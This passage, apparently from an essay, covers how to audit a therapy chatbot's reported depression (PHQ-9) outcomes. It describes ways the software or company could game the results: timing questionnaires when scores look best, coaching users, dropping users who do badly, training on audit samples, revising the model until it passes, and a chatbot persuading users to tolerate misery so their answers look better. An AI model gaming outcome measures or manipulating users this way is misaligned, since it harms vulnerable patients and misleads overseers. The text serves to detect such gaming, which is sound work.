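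England already makes people wait for therapy, so it could assign places in the queue by lottery without lengthening the average wait. Researchers could then measure the short-term effects of treatment, but not the longer-term ones. For those, they could compare two treatments, though this would show only which works better, not whether either works better than no treatment.

Randomisation doesn't prevent gaming after patients have been assigned. A service could stop following up treated patients who did badly, or coach those who stayed to report fewer symptoms. If therapy itself lowered PHQ-9 scores by 1 point and coaching lowered them by another 2, the measured benefit would be 3 points.

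### What an auditor of an AI system would need

An auditor who sees only a chatbot company's average PHQ-9 scores can't tell which of these problems the company has. Most of the necessary evidence already passes through the company's computers, so the main work is keeping it intact and protecting users' privacy.

The auditor would first need a list of everyone who was offered the product, with their starting scores, the reason for any refusal, and the date and last exchange for anyone who left. It could then calculate the recovery rate for everyone on the list and check whether severely depressed users left more often after certain kinds of reply.

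For each questionnaire, the log should show when the app asked for it, any requests the user ignored, every score (including those the company didn't report) and the conversation just before it. Better still, the company could ask a random tenth of users at random times. If scores were lower (better) at the times the software chose, its timing would be making the results look better. The auditor could also compare messages sent shortly before a questionnaire with those sent at other times, and check whether scores rise again a few days later.

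An independent team should follow up a random sample of users. The company shouldn't know who was sampled or see individual answers, because it could give those users special treatment or train its model on the results. Suppose 500 people answered the PHQ-9 both in the app and on the phone with the team, within a few days. Measurement error makes the difference between two such scores vary by about 2.8 points, so the team could detect an average gap of roughly a third of a point. People may answer differently on the phone, but that wouldn't explain a gap that widened after an update.

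To make such comparisons, the company must keep old versions of the model and a record of every version it tested, including those it rejected. New users could be assigned at random to the old or new version, and the auditor would count everyone assigned. The auditor could also give both versions the same saved messages and compare their replies. Experiments on manipulation suggest that the auditor should compare the versions separately for different kinds of users, because an average can hide harm to a few. Comparing versions won't reveal a fault they share, so some users' results still need an outside comparison. If the company keeps revising the model until it passes, each audit needs a fresh sample.

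### When the patient's answer is the only measure

These methods don't establish whether a lower score means less depression. Researchers can check a surgeon's results against death records, but no blood test shows how sad someone has been for the past two weeks. An independent interviewer can ask better questions and notice contradictions, but still relies largely on what the patient reports.

Treatment can also change how people answer without anyone intending to mislead. After months of therapy, a patient may judge "little interest or pleasure in doing things" by a different standard, or have learned to describe exhaustion as a normal reaction to a hard job. A chatbot that talks to someone every day has far more chances to shift those standards than a therapist with an hour a week. If the shift lasts, the patient will give the same answer to an independent caller six months later.

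It isn't clear that every such shift is a distortion. CBT is supposed to change how people interpret their lives, and someone who stops seeing an ordinary setback as proof of failure is better off. But someone whom a chatbot has persuaded to put up with a miserable situation might give the same answers. Evidence from work, sleep or family can sometimes distinguish the two cases, but there is no agreed rule for which to believe when that evidence conflicts with what the patient reports.
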